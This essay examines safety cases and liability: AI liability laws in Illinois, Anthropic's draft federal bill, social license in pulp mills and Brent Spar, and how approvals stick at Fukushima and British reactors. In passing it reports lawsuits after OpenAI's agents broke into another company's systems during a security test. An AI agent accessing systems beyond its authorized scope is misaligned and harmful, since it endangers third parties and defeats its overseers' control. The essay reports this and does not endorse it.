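By mid-April the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would give AI developers sweeping relief, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). That month OpenAI also moved far from its earlier argument for a shield. A spokesperson told Politico that the company would work with Illinois and other states toward a consistent framework, including penalties for non-compliance like those in California and New York, but did not withdraw the company's support for SB 3444. The state senate sent the bill back to its assignments committee on 22 May, according to the legislature's record, *SB3444* (2026).

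Illinois adopted a different bill, SB 315, which requires publication instead of making it a condition of protection from lawsuits. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as modeled on the laws of California and New York. Large developers must publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, the bill covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its requirement for a yearly outside audit is the first of its kind.

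Most of SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that only the state can enforce the law, so an injured person cannot sue a developer for violating it. That does not in itself prevent an ordinary negligence suit, in which the person's lawyers could ask what the auditors found.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

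Federal law could still override state AI laws. In March 2026 the Trump administration recommended that Congress preempt them, though its recommendations have no legal force. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Some of these critics might have been expected to welcome a bill from Anthropic, which had opposed SB 3444.

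Under the draft, model evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the draft would require the government to prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before the Challenger launch. The government would probably have less information than the developer.

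The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A bill can override a state's reporting rules without giving companies immunity from lawsuits, but much depends on the wording. The pesticide statute in *Durnell* says only that states may not add to federal requirements for labeling and packaging, and seven justices read that as barring a cancer patient's suit. If Congress set federal requirements for AI developers and forbade states to add to them, companies would surely argue that a jury's verdict was an addition.

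### Documents that help the other side

Safety documents can also hurt the companies that write them. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026).

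Four days later California sued OpenAI over an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A developer's own documents matter most on the question of foreseeability, because a company that has published an account of what its models might do if safeguards failed will find it hard to claim surprise when one of them does it. Both suits are weeks old, so nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give this kind of evidence.

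Such evidence is useful because the company usually knows its own system best. But it also gives the company a reason to be less candid. Suppose an engineer writes in the propane tank's safety case that both sensors share a power supply and that the company has accepted the risk. If the tank bursts, that sentence may be the most damaging evidence at the trial. If she leaves it out, the injured workers have to prove that the company should have noticed the problem. The company's lawyers would probably prefer that she leave it out, but the plant would then lose a warning that somebody might have acted on.

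SB 3444 would have kept this problem. It would have shielded developers from liability unless they were reckless, and recklessness is easiest to prove with a document in which the company described the danger before going ahead. Developers who wanted that protection would have had good reason to publish reassuring reports.

### The case for safe harbors

A *safe harbor* is a rule that protects a company from some legal penalty if it meets stated conditions. The strongest reason to want one is the engineer's dilemma, since people write more frankly when their words are less likely to be used against them. American aviation already has a narrow version. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA program can usually avoid an FAA penalty, and NASA receives reports of mistakes that might otherwise have gone unreported.

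Supporters also argue that a regulator can weigh a product's benefits as well as its harms. In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a jury sees only the harm from a more dangerous design, because the patients it helped are not in court. The Congressional Research Service adds that uniform national rules appeal to industry and that the fear of lawsuits may delay useful products. Kierans and colleagues argue that mandatory certification of AI faces political obstacles, but that companies might volunteer for strict standards if doing so limited their liability.

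Kierans and colleagues take the idea from nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry must pay after an accident. The cap comes with conditions that SB 3444 lacked. According to PPC Land, reactor owners are liable whether or not they were at fault, and the major companies fund insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island. Nuclear plants also need a license. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, thinks that copying the financial protection without the regulation would mean giving up on preventing the worst accidents.

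A full shield removes the financial incentive that liability gives developers to invest in safety. For example, a $5 million safeguard that would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5% prevents $10 million of expected harm, so under Hand's formula a developer that leaves it out is negligent. A developer that expects to pay for the accident would save money by buying the safeguard. Under SB 3444, it would owe nothing either way, so its reasons to buy the safeguard would have to come from its reputation, its regulators or its conscience.

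However, liability is a weaker incentive when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If the developer could pay at most $500 million before going bankrupt, the safeguard would save it only $2.5 million in expected damages, and the developer would still have no financial reason to buy it. This is an argument against relying on lawsuits for the largest harms, but it favors compulsory insurance over immunity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that requiring insurance would push insurers to work out how large the risks are.

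Critics of preemption also make a reasonable argument, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, that regulators depend on what manufacturers tell them and that lawsuits bring out facts manufacturers withheld. A company that discovers a flaw after approval may have little reason to act on it if nobody can sue. The majority in *Durnell* answered that pesticide makers must report new evidence of harm to the EPA or face penalties, and that anyone can petition the agency to change a label. The strength of that answer depends on whether the agency is willing to reopen a question it has already decided.

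Careful companies also may not need a statute to reward them. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can already reduce its exposure to lawsuits and make insurance easier to get. Wyeth had the same chance to persuade its jury, but it lost because its label was poor.

If legislators want a safe harbor for AI, the device cases suggest three fair conditions. An official should have examined the particular danger, the developer should have to keep to what the official examined, and a developer that hid something should lose the protection. A milder version would still reward good work. It would let a jury presume that a developer with an accepted safety case had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could try to prove otherwise, for example by showing that the reviewer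 had not read the safety case.

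## Public acceptance of hazardous industries

Even if a statute stops injured people from suing a company, its neighbors may still not want it there. People who live near a mine or a paper mill can lobby politicians, boycott the product or block the road even when the company has all the permits it needs. Companies and researchers call these neighbors' continuing tolerance a *social license*.

Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, defines a social license as the extent to which local communities and others with a stake in a project approve of it. Nobody issues this license, so it has no text and no expiry date. Legal permission comes from an official acting under a statute, and a court can rule on whether a company has it. A company can have one without the other. Parliament's vote after the Windscale Inquiry gave BNFL permission to build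 its plant, but it did not make the objectors approve.

Companies write safety cases for regulators, but a safety case that a regulator has accepted may also reassure people who live near the site. Critics worry that it reassures them more than it should.

### Fourteen pulp mills

In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (2002; final version 2004), Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton asked why some companies do more than the law requires. They studied 14 mills making bleached paper pulp in British Columbia, Washington State, Georgia, Australia and New Zealand, and interviewed about 70 people, including managers, regulators and activists. They chose mills with the same basic technology to limit the effect of differences in machinery. The sample was not random, because they deliberately included some mills with excellent reputations and some without.

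Most of the mills polluted much less than the law allowed. At the nine mills where the researchers could compare discharges with permits, organic pollution averaged 38% of the permitted amount.

The companion paper, *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003), examined why some mills were still much cleaner than others. Regulation had driven large improvements since the 1960s but did not explain the remaining gap. Mills under the same regulator differed from each other as much as mills under different ones.

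Two mills in Washington State, subject to the same laws and agencies, suggest that local scrutiny also affects how much a mill pollutes. One stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and commuters, and its environmental manager met most of the local activist groups two or three times a month. The other was the main employer in a small company town, miles from the nearest large city. The city mill discharged about 1,270 kilograms of organic pollution a day and the small-town mill about 4,730, although the small-town mill belonged to a larger, richer company.

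The comparison is less direct than it looks because the small-town mill used a second, much dirtier process for part of its production, and the researchers had to estimate what the mill would have discharged without it.

They also could not quantify community pressure, since activists demanded different things from different mills, but they could score management. Before analyzing the pollution figures, they used the interviews to place each mill on a scale that ran up to "true believer". Mills at the top averaged about 1,290 kilograms of organic pollution a day, the next group 2,300, the next 3,610 and the "reluctant compliers" 4,730. The only mill in that last group with pollution figures was again the small-town mill, so both findings depend heavily on it. The other three groups stay in the same order without it.

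The effects of management and outside pressure are hard to separate because companies respond to pressure differently. After Greenpeace activists climbed one company's headquarters and hung a banner from it, officials there called the protest a wake-up call. A New Zealand mill that Greenpeace targeted went to court and started its own media campaign. Community pressure probably explains a real part of the difference between mills, but 14 mills are too few to measure how large a part.

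The interviews are better evidence of how the pressure works. Neighbors' complaints made regulators more likely to enforce existing rules. Activists also got the rules tightened. In 1988, scientists found dioxins, a group of very toxic chemicals, in shellfish near British Columbia mills. Greenpeace then campaigned hard, and in 1991 the province ordered mills to stop discharging chlorinated organic compounds by the end of 2002. Some mills also spent money that no law required. One paid $13 million for odor control, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50.

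Customers limit how far companies will go beyond what the law requires. A Canadian company invested early in chlorine-free pulp, found that buyers would not pay extra for it, lost money and replaced its managing director. Mills are also large and easy to find, unlike the many small companies in trucking, which the same researchers later studied in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009). According to *The Social Licence as a Form of Regulation*, social pressure is unlikely to push small and medium-sized firms beyond what the law requires.

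### Trust and fair treatment

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, who worked on disputes between mining companies and their neighbors, divided social license into levels. The propane tank's neighbors show how the levels differ.

| Level | What a company needs to reach it | What the tank's neighbors do |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | Nothing | Block the gate |
| Acceptance | Legitimacy, meaning that people think it has a right to be there | Put up with the tank and keep an eye on it |
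| Approval | Credibility, meaning that it gives honest answers and keeps its promises | Speak up for the company at a council meeting |
| Identification | Trust, meaning that people will rely on it when they can't check | Treat the company's troubles as their own |

This scheme leaves out how dangerous the tank is. A company could reach the top level by being friendly, generous and honest about everything it knew, even if its two sensors shared a power supply.

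*The paths to social licence to operate* (Moffat and Zhang, 2014) followed residents' opinions over time in an Australian mining region. It used path analysis, a statistical method for estimating whether one thing affects another directly or through a third. Three things affected residents' acceptance of the mine by changing how much they trusted the company: the mine's damage to local social infrastructure, the quality of their contact with company staff, and whether they felt the staff treated them fairly.

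Two of the three concern how the company treats people, and residents can judge the other for themselves. None is an engineer's estimate of the chance of an accident. The study therefore gives companies good reason to take fairness seriously, but it doesn't show whether a sound safety case would also have increased acceptance. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Residents who already like a mine may remember its staff as more polite than other residents do, and following people over time reduces this problem without removing it.

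People who can't check a company's engineering can sensibly judge the company by how it behaves, since one that misleads them about truck traffic may also mislead them about gas leaks. In Downer's account, the FAA judges engineers for the same reason, but its staff know the engineers who do the work. Residents are more likely to know the company's community relations officer, who may be honest but not know how the sensors are wired.

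### Brent Spar

The Brent Spar was a floating oil storage buoy in the North Sea that Shell stopped needing in 1991. Shell commissioned a study that identified sinking it in the deep Atlantic as the best option for the environment, taking cost and safety into account. Ministers approved the plan, and the Scottish Office issued a license for dumping at sea and a separate authorization covering radioactive material, according to Hansard (1995). Shell intended to sink the buoy in about 2,300 meters of water, some 240 kilometers northwest of the Hebrides.

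Greenpeace activists boarded the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, on 30 April 1995. Television stations around the world showed the occupation, and drivers in Germany boycotted Shell's petrol stations. On 20 June, Shell gave up its plan to sink the buoy in the Atlantic. The environment secretary's office learned of the decision from a telephone call and a fax.

At the height of the campaign, Greenpeace claimed that the buoy could still contain more than 5,000 tons of oil, according to The Independent. Shell said it held 100 tons of oily sludge, most of it harmless silt. In September, Greenpeace apologized for its mistake. Its British director, Peter Melchett, wrote in a letter quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995) that the group had worried because nobody had fully analyzed the contents before Shell decided to dump the buoy. An independent inventory in November broadly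 confirmed Shell's figures.

The document was not very sound, although Shell and several ministers said that a sound document had lost to a false rumor. *The beached buoy* (Rice, 1996), written by a deep-sea biologist who served on the official scientific review, says that the studies behind the license contained "a number of glaring errors". Shell's consultants may have been working outside their own fields. Scientists at the Scottish Association for Marine Science, who probably knew the disposal area better than anyone, criticized the studies severely.

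The official review found that government departments and the consultants had not appreciated how much the decision depended on knowledge of the deep ocean. They had paid little attention to storms and currents on the sea floor, Times Higher Education reported. Much of the documentation was secret, so other scientists couldn't check it. The review also concluded that sinking the buoy would have had a very small effect on the ocean as a whole, and an appreciable one only within a few square kilometers. It took no position on whether Shell should have sunk the buoy. Rice concluded that Shell had been right for the wrong reasons.

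The approved study got Shell the legal permission it needed and the government's loyal support, and its conclusion about the environment was probably about right. But it did not persuade the public or give Shell a quick answer when Greenpeace made its claim about the oil. When an MP asked whether the government had ordered an independent body to sample the contents, the energy minister replied that independent surveys had "enabled Shell to assess the contents", according to Hansard. The official figure was therefore Shell's own, and people no longer believed Shell. An independent inventory before the license would have cost little compared with the boycott.

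A trusted inventory might not have saved Shell's plan to dump the Brent Spar at sea. Greenpeace objected to dumping anything at sea, whatever it contained, and the protest was already large when Greenpeace announced its estimate of the contents. Rice thought that few members of the public shared that principle and that frightening claims about the contents had swayed them. If he was right, a trusted inventory would have removed much of the fear. In its *Brent Spar Dossier*, Shell concedes that it had the support of independent scientists but "did not win public acceptance".

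The protest also led the countries bordering the north-east Atlantic to ban the dumping of steel oil installations in 1998, and workers took the Brent Spar apart on shore. In 2019 Greenpeace boarded platforms in the same oil field because Shell, again with the British government's support, wanted to leave some structures in place (Hacke, 2023). This time the Dutch government had the plan evaluated, and the resulting report, *Brent Decommissioning Derogation*, concludes that Shell's assessment was probably insufficient for officials to reach a reasoned decision on a permit.

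### What the neighbors can check

People draw opposite lessons from cases like these. Some think safety documents win public tolerance that then takes the place of safety. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies this view to AI. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which draws on his work, argues that certifying the most capable models would help companies keep their products secret and give them no reason to worry about the actual risks. The article compares this with the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold contaminated peanuts despite a certification system. Nine people died, and the chief executive, who had staff repeat failed salmonella tests until one came back negative, went to prison.

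The peanut case shows that a dishonest company can defeat a certificate, which is a weaker point than Dobbe needs. The mills are a subtler example. One manager compared a good relationship with the public to "a positive bank account" that a company could draw on when something went wrong. Some mills tried to build goodwill with publicity in local schools, or offered a town better drinking water if it would drop its objections to certain emissions. At one mill, local goodwill was so strong that Greenpeace met a hostile reception and moved on to easier targets. That mill may have deserved its goodwill, but a worse mill could also have gained some through publicity or offers like these.

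Others think social license adds a check that formal approval lacks. The best evidence is that mills cut their pollution well below the legal limits, and that deep-sea scientists got a proper hearing on the Brent Spar only after the protest. *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, makes a similar argument about BP's oil disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. Few people outside the industry had taken part in discussing the risks of deep-water drilling, so after the blowout, the public could not say whether BP had taken adequate precautions and had no reason to defend the company.

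Which view fits depends largely on what people can notice. Anyone can smell a pulp mill, so the mills worked hard to reduce the smell. Managers of one mill beside a busy highway thought the big issue was the plume from the stack, which was 99.5% water. Dioxin, which is far more dangerous and has no smell, became a public issue because chemists learned to detect tiny amounts of it and people had already heard that it was poisonous.

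Neighbors have less evidence about the risk of a rare explosion than about everyday pollution, because even a dangerous platform will probably go years without exploding. Public pressure is therefore a useful check on the company and its regulator when the problem is everyday pollution, but the public mostly has to judge the risk of rare disasters from the company's reputation or official documents. The worry that these documents win companies undeserved tolerance is thus much stronger for rare disasters.

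Publishing the documents would narrow that gap, because outside experts could do for an explosion what the chemists did for dioxin. Evidence from the mills is encouraging. In New Zealand, managers paid far more attention to local concerns after the law gave people the right to challenge a mill's permit. In British Columbia, managers feared the government's published scorecard of each mill's environmental record, and some found the public more demanding than the regulators.

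Protesters can also be wrong. If the official review was right about the effects on the deep sea, they stopped a plan that would have done little harm, and Shell had to pay to find an alternative, with taxpayers sharing the cost through tax relief.

### Who decides whether a company has a social license

The idea of a social license came out of business, and companies have had a large influence on what it means. According to Vanclay, an executive at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel told a newspaper in 1998 that her colleagues had looked for a definition and found none, "so we made one up". They defined it as meeting social expectations beyond what the law requires. The company then changed how it logged, and Greenpeace toasted it with champagne. In 1996, a British investment columnist had noted that United Utilities, which had committed itself to principles that included keeping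 a strong social license, was almost always in public controversy and employed an unusually long list of public relations advisers.

A company that measures its own social license chooses whom to ask. In 1996 the deputy chairman of the mining company BHP admitted a mistake over the Ok Tedi mine in Papua New Guinea, whose waste had polluted a river system. He said that BHP had talked to people along the river, but that the group living where the sediment was worst had not been "sufficiently clearly in our sights". A survey that left out this group might have shown healthy support for the mine.

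Parsons, Lacey and Moffat (2014), in *Maintaining legitimacy of a contested practice*, interviewed 16 managers in the Australian mining industry about what they understood by "social license to operate", and compared their answers with ideas such as legitimacy, approval and consent. The differences matter because a manager who treats the absence of protest as a license will count a family as supporters even if they have not consented to the mine and put up with it only because they have nowhere else to go.

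Outside organisations can measure public acceptance instead of the company. CSIRO (2019), Australia's national science agency, surveyed public attitudes to mining for the Australian government, and tested whether information about a mine's benefits, or about its dealings with the community, changed people's trust and acceptance. Outside measurement keeps the company from biasing the results, but it doesn't answer the objection in *The Normativity of Social Licence* that acceptance by the people affected is only one consideration in deciding whether a practice should go ahead. Residents of a town that depends on one mill may tolerate pollution that they would reject if they had other jobs to go to.

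### Do people believe AI developers?

AI developers have no neighbors in the ordinary sense, so opinion surveys are the closest thing to a measure of their social license. In an August 2024 survey, published by the Pew Research Center in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

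People who doubt both the government and the companies want someone else to check AI systems. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 72% of Americans thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety, far more than chose the government or the companies. Four in five wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in March 2025 that 88% of people thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

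These surveys asked about principles, and hardly any respondents will have read a developer's safety document or know what testing a model involves. Opinion may also have shifted since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. But the answers suggest that a safety case would earn little public trust if the developer wrote and approved it alone, and might earn a good deal if an independent expert signed it. Even with the outside audits that Illinois will require, most people who hear that a developer passed will have no way to tell whether the auditor was strict.

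## Why accepted safety cases are hard to reopen

Even a strict reviewer can judge only the evidence that exists when they make the decision. Later evidence may show that they should have rejected the safety case, but once accepted, it tends to stand. This resembles what economists call *lock-in*, where a choice becomes hard to undo.

### The burden of proof after acceptance

Before a safety case is accepted, the company has to show that its plant is safe enough, and the plant stays shut until it does. After acceptance, the plant runs until somebody shows that it should stop. An unresolved disagreement among experts about a hazard, which would have counted against the company before acceptance, then counts in its favor.

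British offshore law reduces the difficulty of reopening an accepted safety case but does not remove it. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* set no expiry date for an acceptance, so it can last as long as the installation. The duty holder must review the safety case at least every five years, but it carries out the review itself and keeps operating without waiting for a decision. The review does not renew the acceptance.

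If the company wants to change something important, such as moving a platform to a new location, the burden of proof returns to it. It must submit a revised safety case, normally three months ahead, and wait for acceptance. But HSE's circular on the older 2005 regulations lets a company start work on a major modification before the regulator has accepted the revision, as long as it doesn't operate the modified installation. The company may have spent most of the money by the time the regulator decides, which could make the revision harder to reject.

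If the British regulator wants a safety case changed, it must give reasons and allow the duty holder at least 28 days to respond. But if it notifies the duty holder that the precautions in the safety case are insufficient to meet the law, the installation must stop operating until the regulator changes its mind. A company whose activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident must also reduce that risk, suspending the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours. The regulator can therefore stop a platform quickly, but only if someone notices a reason to stop it.

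### The American backfit rule

American nuclear law deliberately makes reopening harder. A *backfit* is a change to a reactor, or to how a company runs it, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires after granting permission, because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Under the current text, eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC must normally first produce a documented analysis showing that the change would substantially increase the protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost.

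Either condition can block a sensible change. If a similar rule covered the propane tank, the third level sensor, which ALARP might require, would fail the cost test because it costs twice as much as the harm it would prevent. A warning label that cost £50 and prevented £500 of harm would pass the cost test but might still be rejected because the gain in safety is small. The NRC also counts the plant's lost production during the work as a cost, so an expensive shutdown weighs against requiring the change.

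The cost test does not apply to a change that brings a plant into line with its license, the NRC's rules or the operator's written commitments. It also does not apply when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the NRC is redefining how much protection is adequate. The NRC must require any change needed for adequate protection, and in an emergency it can order the change first and document its reasons later.

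The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule twice. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the 1985 version because it let the NRC consider cost when deciding what protection was adequate. The NRC rewrote the rule, and the group sued again, arguing that the cost test had a "built-in bias" and that the NRC needed "objective criteria" for telling necessary improvements from optional ones. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the court upheld the new rule without such criteria, though it left the group free to challenge particular uses of it. Whether the cost test applies to an improvement therefore depends largely on how the NRC classifies it.

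After the Fukushima accident in Japan, the NRC treated similar hazards differently. In March 2012 it ordered every American plant to prepare for a long loss of power, without applying a cost test, because it considered this a matter of adequate protection. Its staff also recommended filters for the emergency vents of reactors like those at Fukushima. The staff calculated that the filters would cost more than the benefits it could quantify, and the commissioners never required them.

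Accepted safety cases may soon become even harder to reopen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed new limits on the changes it can require under its newer licensing procedures.

### Five percent before, 20 percent after

An invented example shows how a reasonable reviewer can leave a dangerous system running. The system might cause harm equal to a loss of 100. Refusing permission means losing benefits of 5, so the reviewer should refuse if the chance of harm is above 5%. Once the system is running, people depend on it, and stopping it causes a further loss of 15. The total loss from stopping is now 20, so the reviewer should stop it only if the chance of harm is above 20%.

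| Chance of harm | Expected harm | Before approval (refusing costs 5) | After approval (stopping costs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | Approve | Keep running |
| 12% | 12 | Refuse | Keep running |
| 25% | 25 | Refuse | Stop |

Once a safety case has been accepted, evidence of a 12% chance of harm may not change the decision, even though it would have blocked approval. The FAA was in roughly this position between the two 737 MAX crashes, when it let the aircraft keep flying despite its own forecast of more fatal crashes.

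Approval is harder to withdraw than to obtain, partly because the burden of proof shifts from the company to the regulator once approval is granted. Suppose half the experts put the risk at 2% and the other half at 22%, which averages 12%. Before approval, the company would be refused because it can't show that the risk is below 5%. If the system were already approved, the same evidence would leave the approval in place, because the regulator can't show that the risk is above 20%.

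A reviewer who knows that an approved system is hard to stop should sometimes wait before deciding. Suppose a disaster would be a loss of 100, refusing permission a loss of 5, and a year's delay a loss of 1. The best estimate of the chance of disaster today is 4%, and a year's study will show either that it is 12%, which is one-third likely, or that it is zero. Approving now has an expected loss of 4, because even the bad result won't stop the system later. Waiting has an expected loss of 1 + (1/3 × 5), or about 2.7, because the reviewer would refuse permission only after the bad result. If stopping the system later caused no more loss than refusing it, there would be much less reason to wait, since the reviewer could approve now and withdraw permission if the study went badly.

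### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ordered the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, in 1966. The government licensed a plant designed for a tsunami 3.122 meters high, a height based on the waves from the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis, and TEPCO raised its assumed height to between 5.4 and 5.7 meters, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The company also raised pumps and made buildings more watertight.

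In July that year a government earthquake panel concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 meters at the plant, where the reactor buildings stood on ground 10 meters above the sea.

TEPCO's managers asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further and built no new defenses in the meantime. They gave the 15.7-meter estimate to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), on 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site to a height of about 14 meters. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

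The seismology was uncertain. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a Cabinet Secretariat chapter in the final report of the Japanese government's inquiry, describes interviews with seismologists, who were split. Some, including Kunihiko Shimazaki, thought that a few centuries of records were too short to rule out an earthquake off Fukushima. Others thought that such earthquakes occurred only in particular places. Hardly anyone expected magnitude 9, and the 2011 earthquake seems to have combined two kinds that researchers had studied separately. TEPCO's calculation came close to the actual tsunami height by assuming a different earthquake.

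With the plant already running, TEPCO and NISA treated that split as a reason for more research, whereas a regulator could have refused a new plant because of it. TEPCO also estimated that the chance of a tsunami higher than the plant's design allowed was about one in 10,000 a year, and concluded that the risk was not high. But if most such waves would have caused a meltdown, the risk of severe core damage from tsunamis alone would have been about as high as the American benchmark for all causes combined.

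The Japanese parliament's independent commission, NAIIC, called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. By its account, TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The regulator NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave no specific instructions. NISA had also told operators that they need not consider a total loss of power, then asked them to write the report explaining why. TEPCO resisted new rules because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

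*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) returns to the delay with material from the criminal investigation and trials, and argues that managers should not override engineers' technical judgment without good reason when lives are at stake. In 2019, however, a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of negligence because it did not think the 2002 warning was reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. A reviewer of a running plant also has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to require a shutdown, but the same warning might well have been strong enough to justify refusing a new plant.

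Acting on the estimate might not have saved the plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, partly because the real tsunami was larger than the predicted one and came from a different direction, so a sea wall designed for the prediction would probably have failed. But TEPCO had options besides building a wall or closing the plant, such as waterproofing the generator rooms or putting spare batteries on high ground. NAIIC thought TEPCO might have prevented the accident if it had adopted measures that American regulators ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to help plants cope with losing large areas to fire or explosion. NISA had never passed these measures on to TEPCO.

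### Cracked graphite in British reactors

Most of Britain's working nuclear power stations are advanced gas-cooled reactors, run by the French company EDF. Each core is a stack of graphite bricks with channels for the fuel and for the control rods that shut the reactor down. Radiation and the hot carbon dioxide coolant slowly damage the bricks, which can't be replaced. The most serious damage is *keyway root cracking*, which starts at slots on the outside of a brick. If enough bricks crack, the core may distort and the control rods may not go in properly. Power Magazine reports that this cracking will typically determine when these reactors must close permanently.

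EDF's safety cases limit how much cracking is acceptable. In March 2018, EDF shut one reactor at Hunterston, in western Scotland, for an inspection. It found that the estimated number of cracked bricks had passed the limit of 350. The reactor stayed shut for more than two years while EDF prepared a case for running with more cracks and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed it. ONR then let the reactor run for a limited period before the next inspection. EDF closed the whole station in January 2022, over a year earlier than planned.

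This worked partly because cracks are easier to observe than the chance of an earthquake. The license also helped, because a British operator that shuts a reactor down for maintenance needs ONR's consent to restart it. ONR (2026) describes an inspection at Heysham 1, in north-west England, that gathered evidence for one of these decisions. Because the reactor is already off, some of the cost of stopping has already been incurred, and the operator must again show that running the reactor is safe.

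The limits have moved, though. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7810* (2022) covers a case for running two other stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, after keyway root cracking had begun. ONR's *EC 371321 / 371221 Long Term KWR Cracking Safety Case Graphite Assessment* (2024) examines a later EDF case that justified more damage than the existing one allowed. This may resemble NASA's handling of the Challenger O-rings, but EDF needs another organization to agree, whereas Lawrence Mulloy at NASA could waive his own launch constraint.

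ONR has been arguing with EDF about cracking in the Torness reactors. *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running*, an investigation by The Ferret based on heavily redacted files that ONR released in 2026, reports that the estimated number of cracked bricks in one reactor rose from 585 in March 2025 to 782 that August. In the other reactor, where EDF found the first crack in May 2025, the estimate had reached 62 by February 2026. ONR's specialists noticed a "trend of under-predicting cracking". EDF also accepted that it had made errors in measuring crack widths, and corrected them.

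EDF wants to relax the limit on how much damage Torness may run with, but a series of meetings in 2025 did not produce an agreement. Campaigners called continued operation "gambling with public safety". ONR replied that the current number of cracks does not threaten the safety margins, and EDF said it has high confidence that it can always shut the reactors down.

ONR acknowledges on a page about its research that cracking at the high end of expectations has undermined its confidence that EDF can stay within its safety case limits. A limit works only if the operator stops before crossing it, and an operator that keeps predicting too few cracks may cross it between inspections.

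EDF has moved the closing dates of its nuclear stations both earlier and later. In 2016 it planned to run Torness until 2030. In 2021 it changed the date to 2028 because it expected cracking, and in 2024 it went back to 2030. Heysham 1 and Hartlepool, which were due to stop in March 2026, will now run until March 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Further life extension of two UK nuclear power stations*. EDF treats all these dates as forecasts that depend on inspections and on ONR. The absence of an accident so far is weak evidence that the limits are right, but the reopening was real, since one reactor stood idle for two years because of a numerical limit in its own safety case.

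### Reasons to leave an approval alone

Stopping a reactor does harm, because its electricity has to be replaced, often by burning gas, and because workers and towns depend on the plant. In the example above, a regulator that ignored this and stopped every system at a 5% risk would do more harm than good.

Frequent changes can also be bad for safety. A hurried modification can make a plant harder to run, so the NRC has to consider whether a backfit would add complexity. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined backfitting when the 1985 version of the rule was new. It found that the NRC and the utilities couldn't agree on what a backfit was, and concluded that the NRC should not impose new requirements without a documented analysis and a senior official's approval.

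Companies are also reluctant to spend billions on a reactor if the regulator may order a redesign halfway through construction. The NRC says that its backfitting process ensures "discipline, predictability, and optimal use" of resources. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes a similar argument, "regulatory stability", for letting a license to manufacture reactors last 40 years instead of at most 15.

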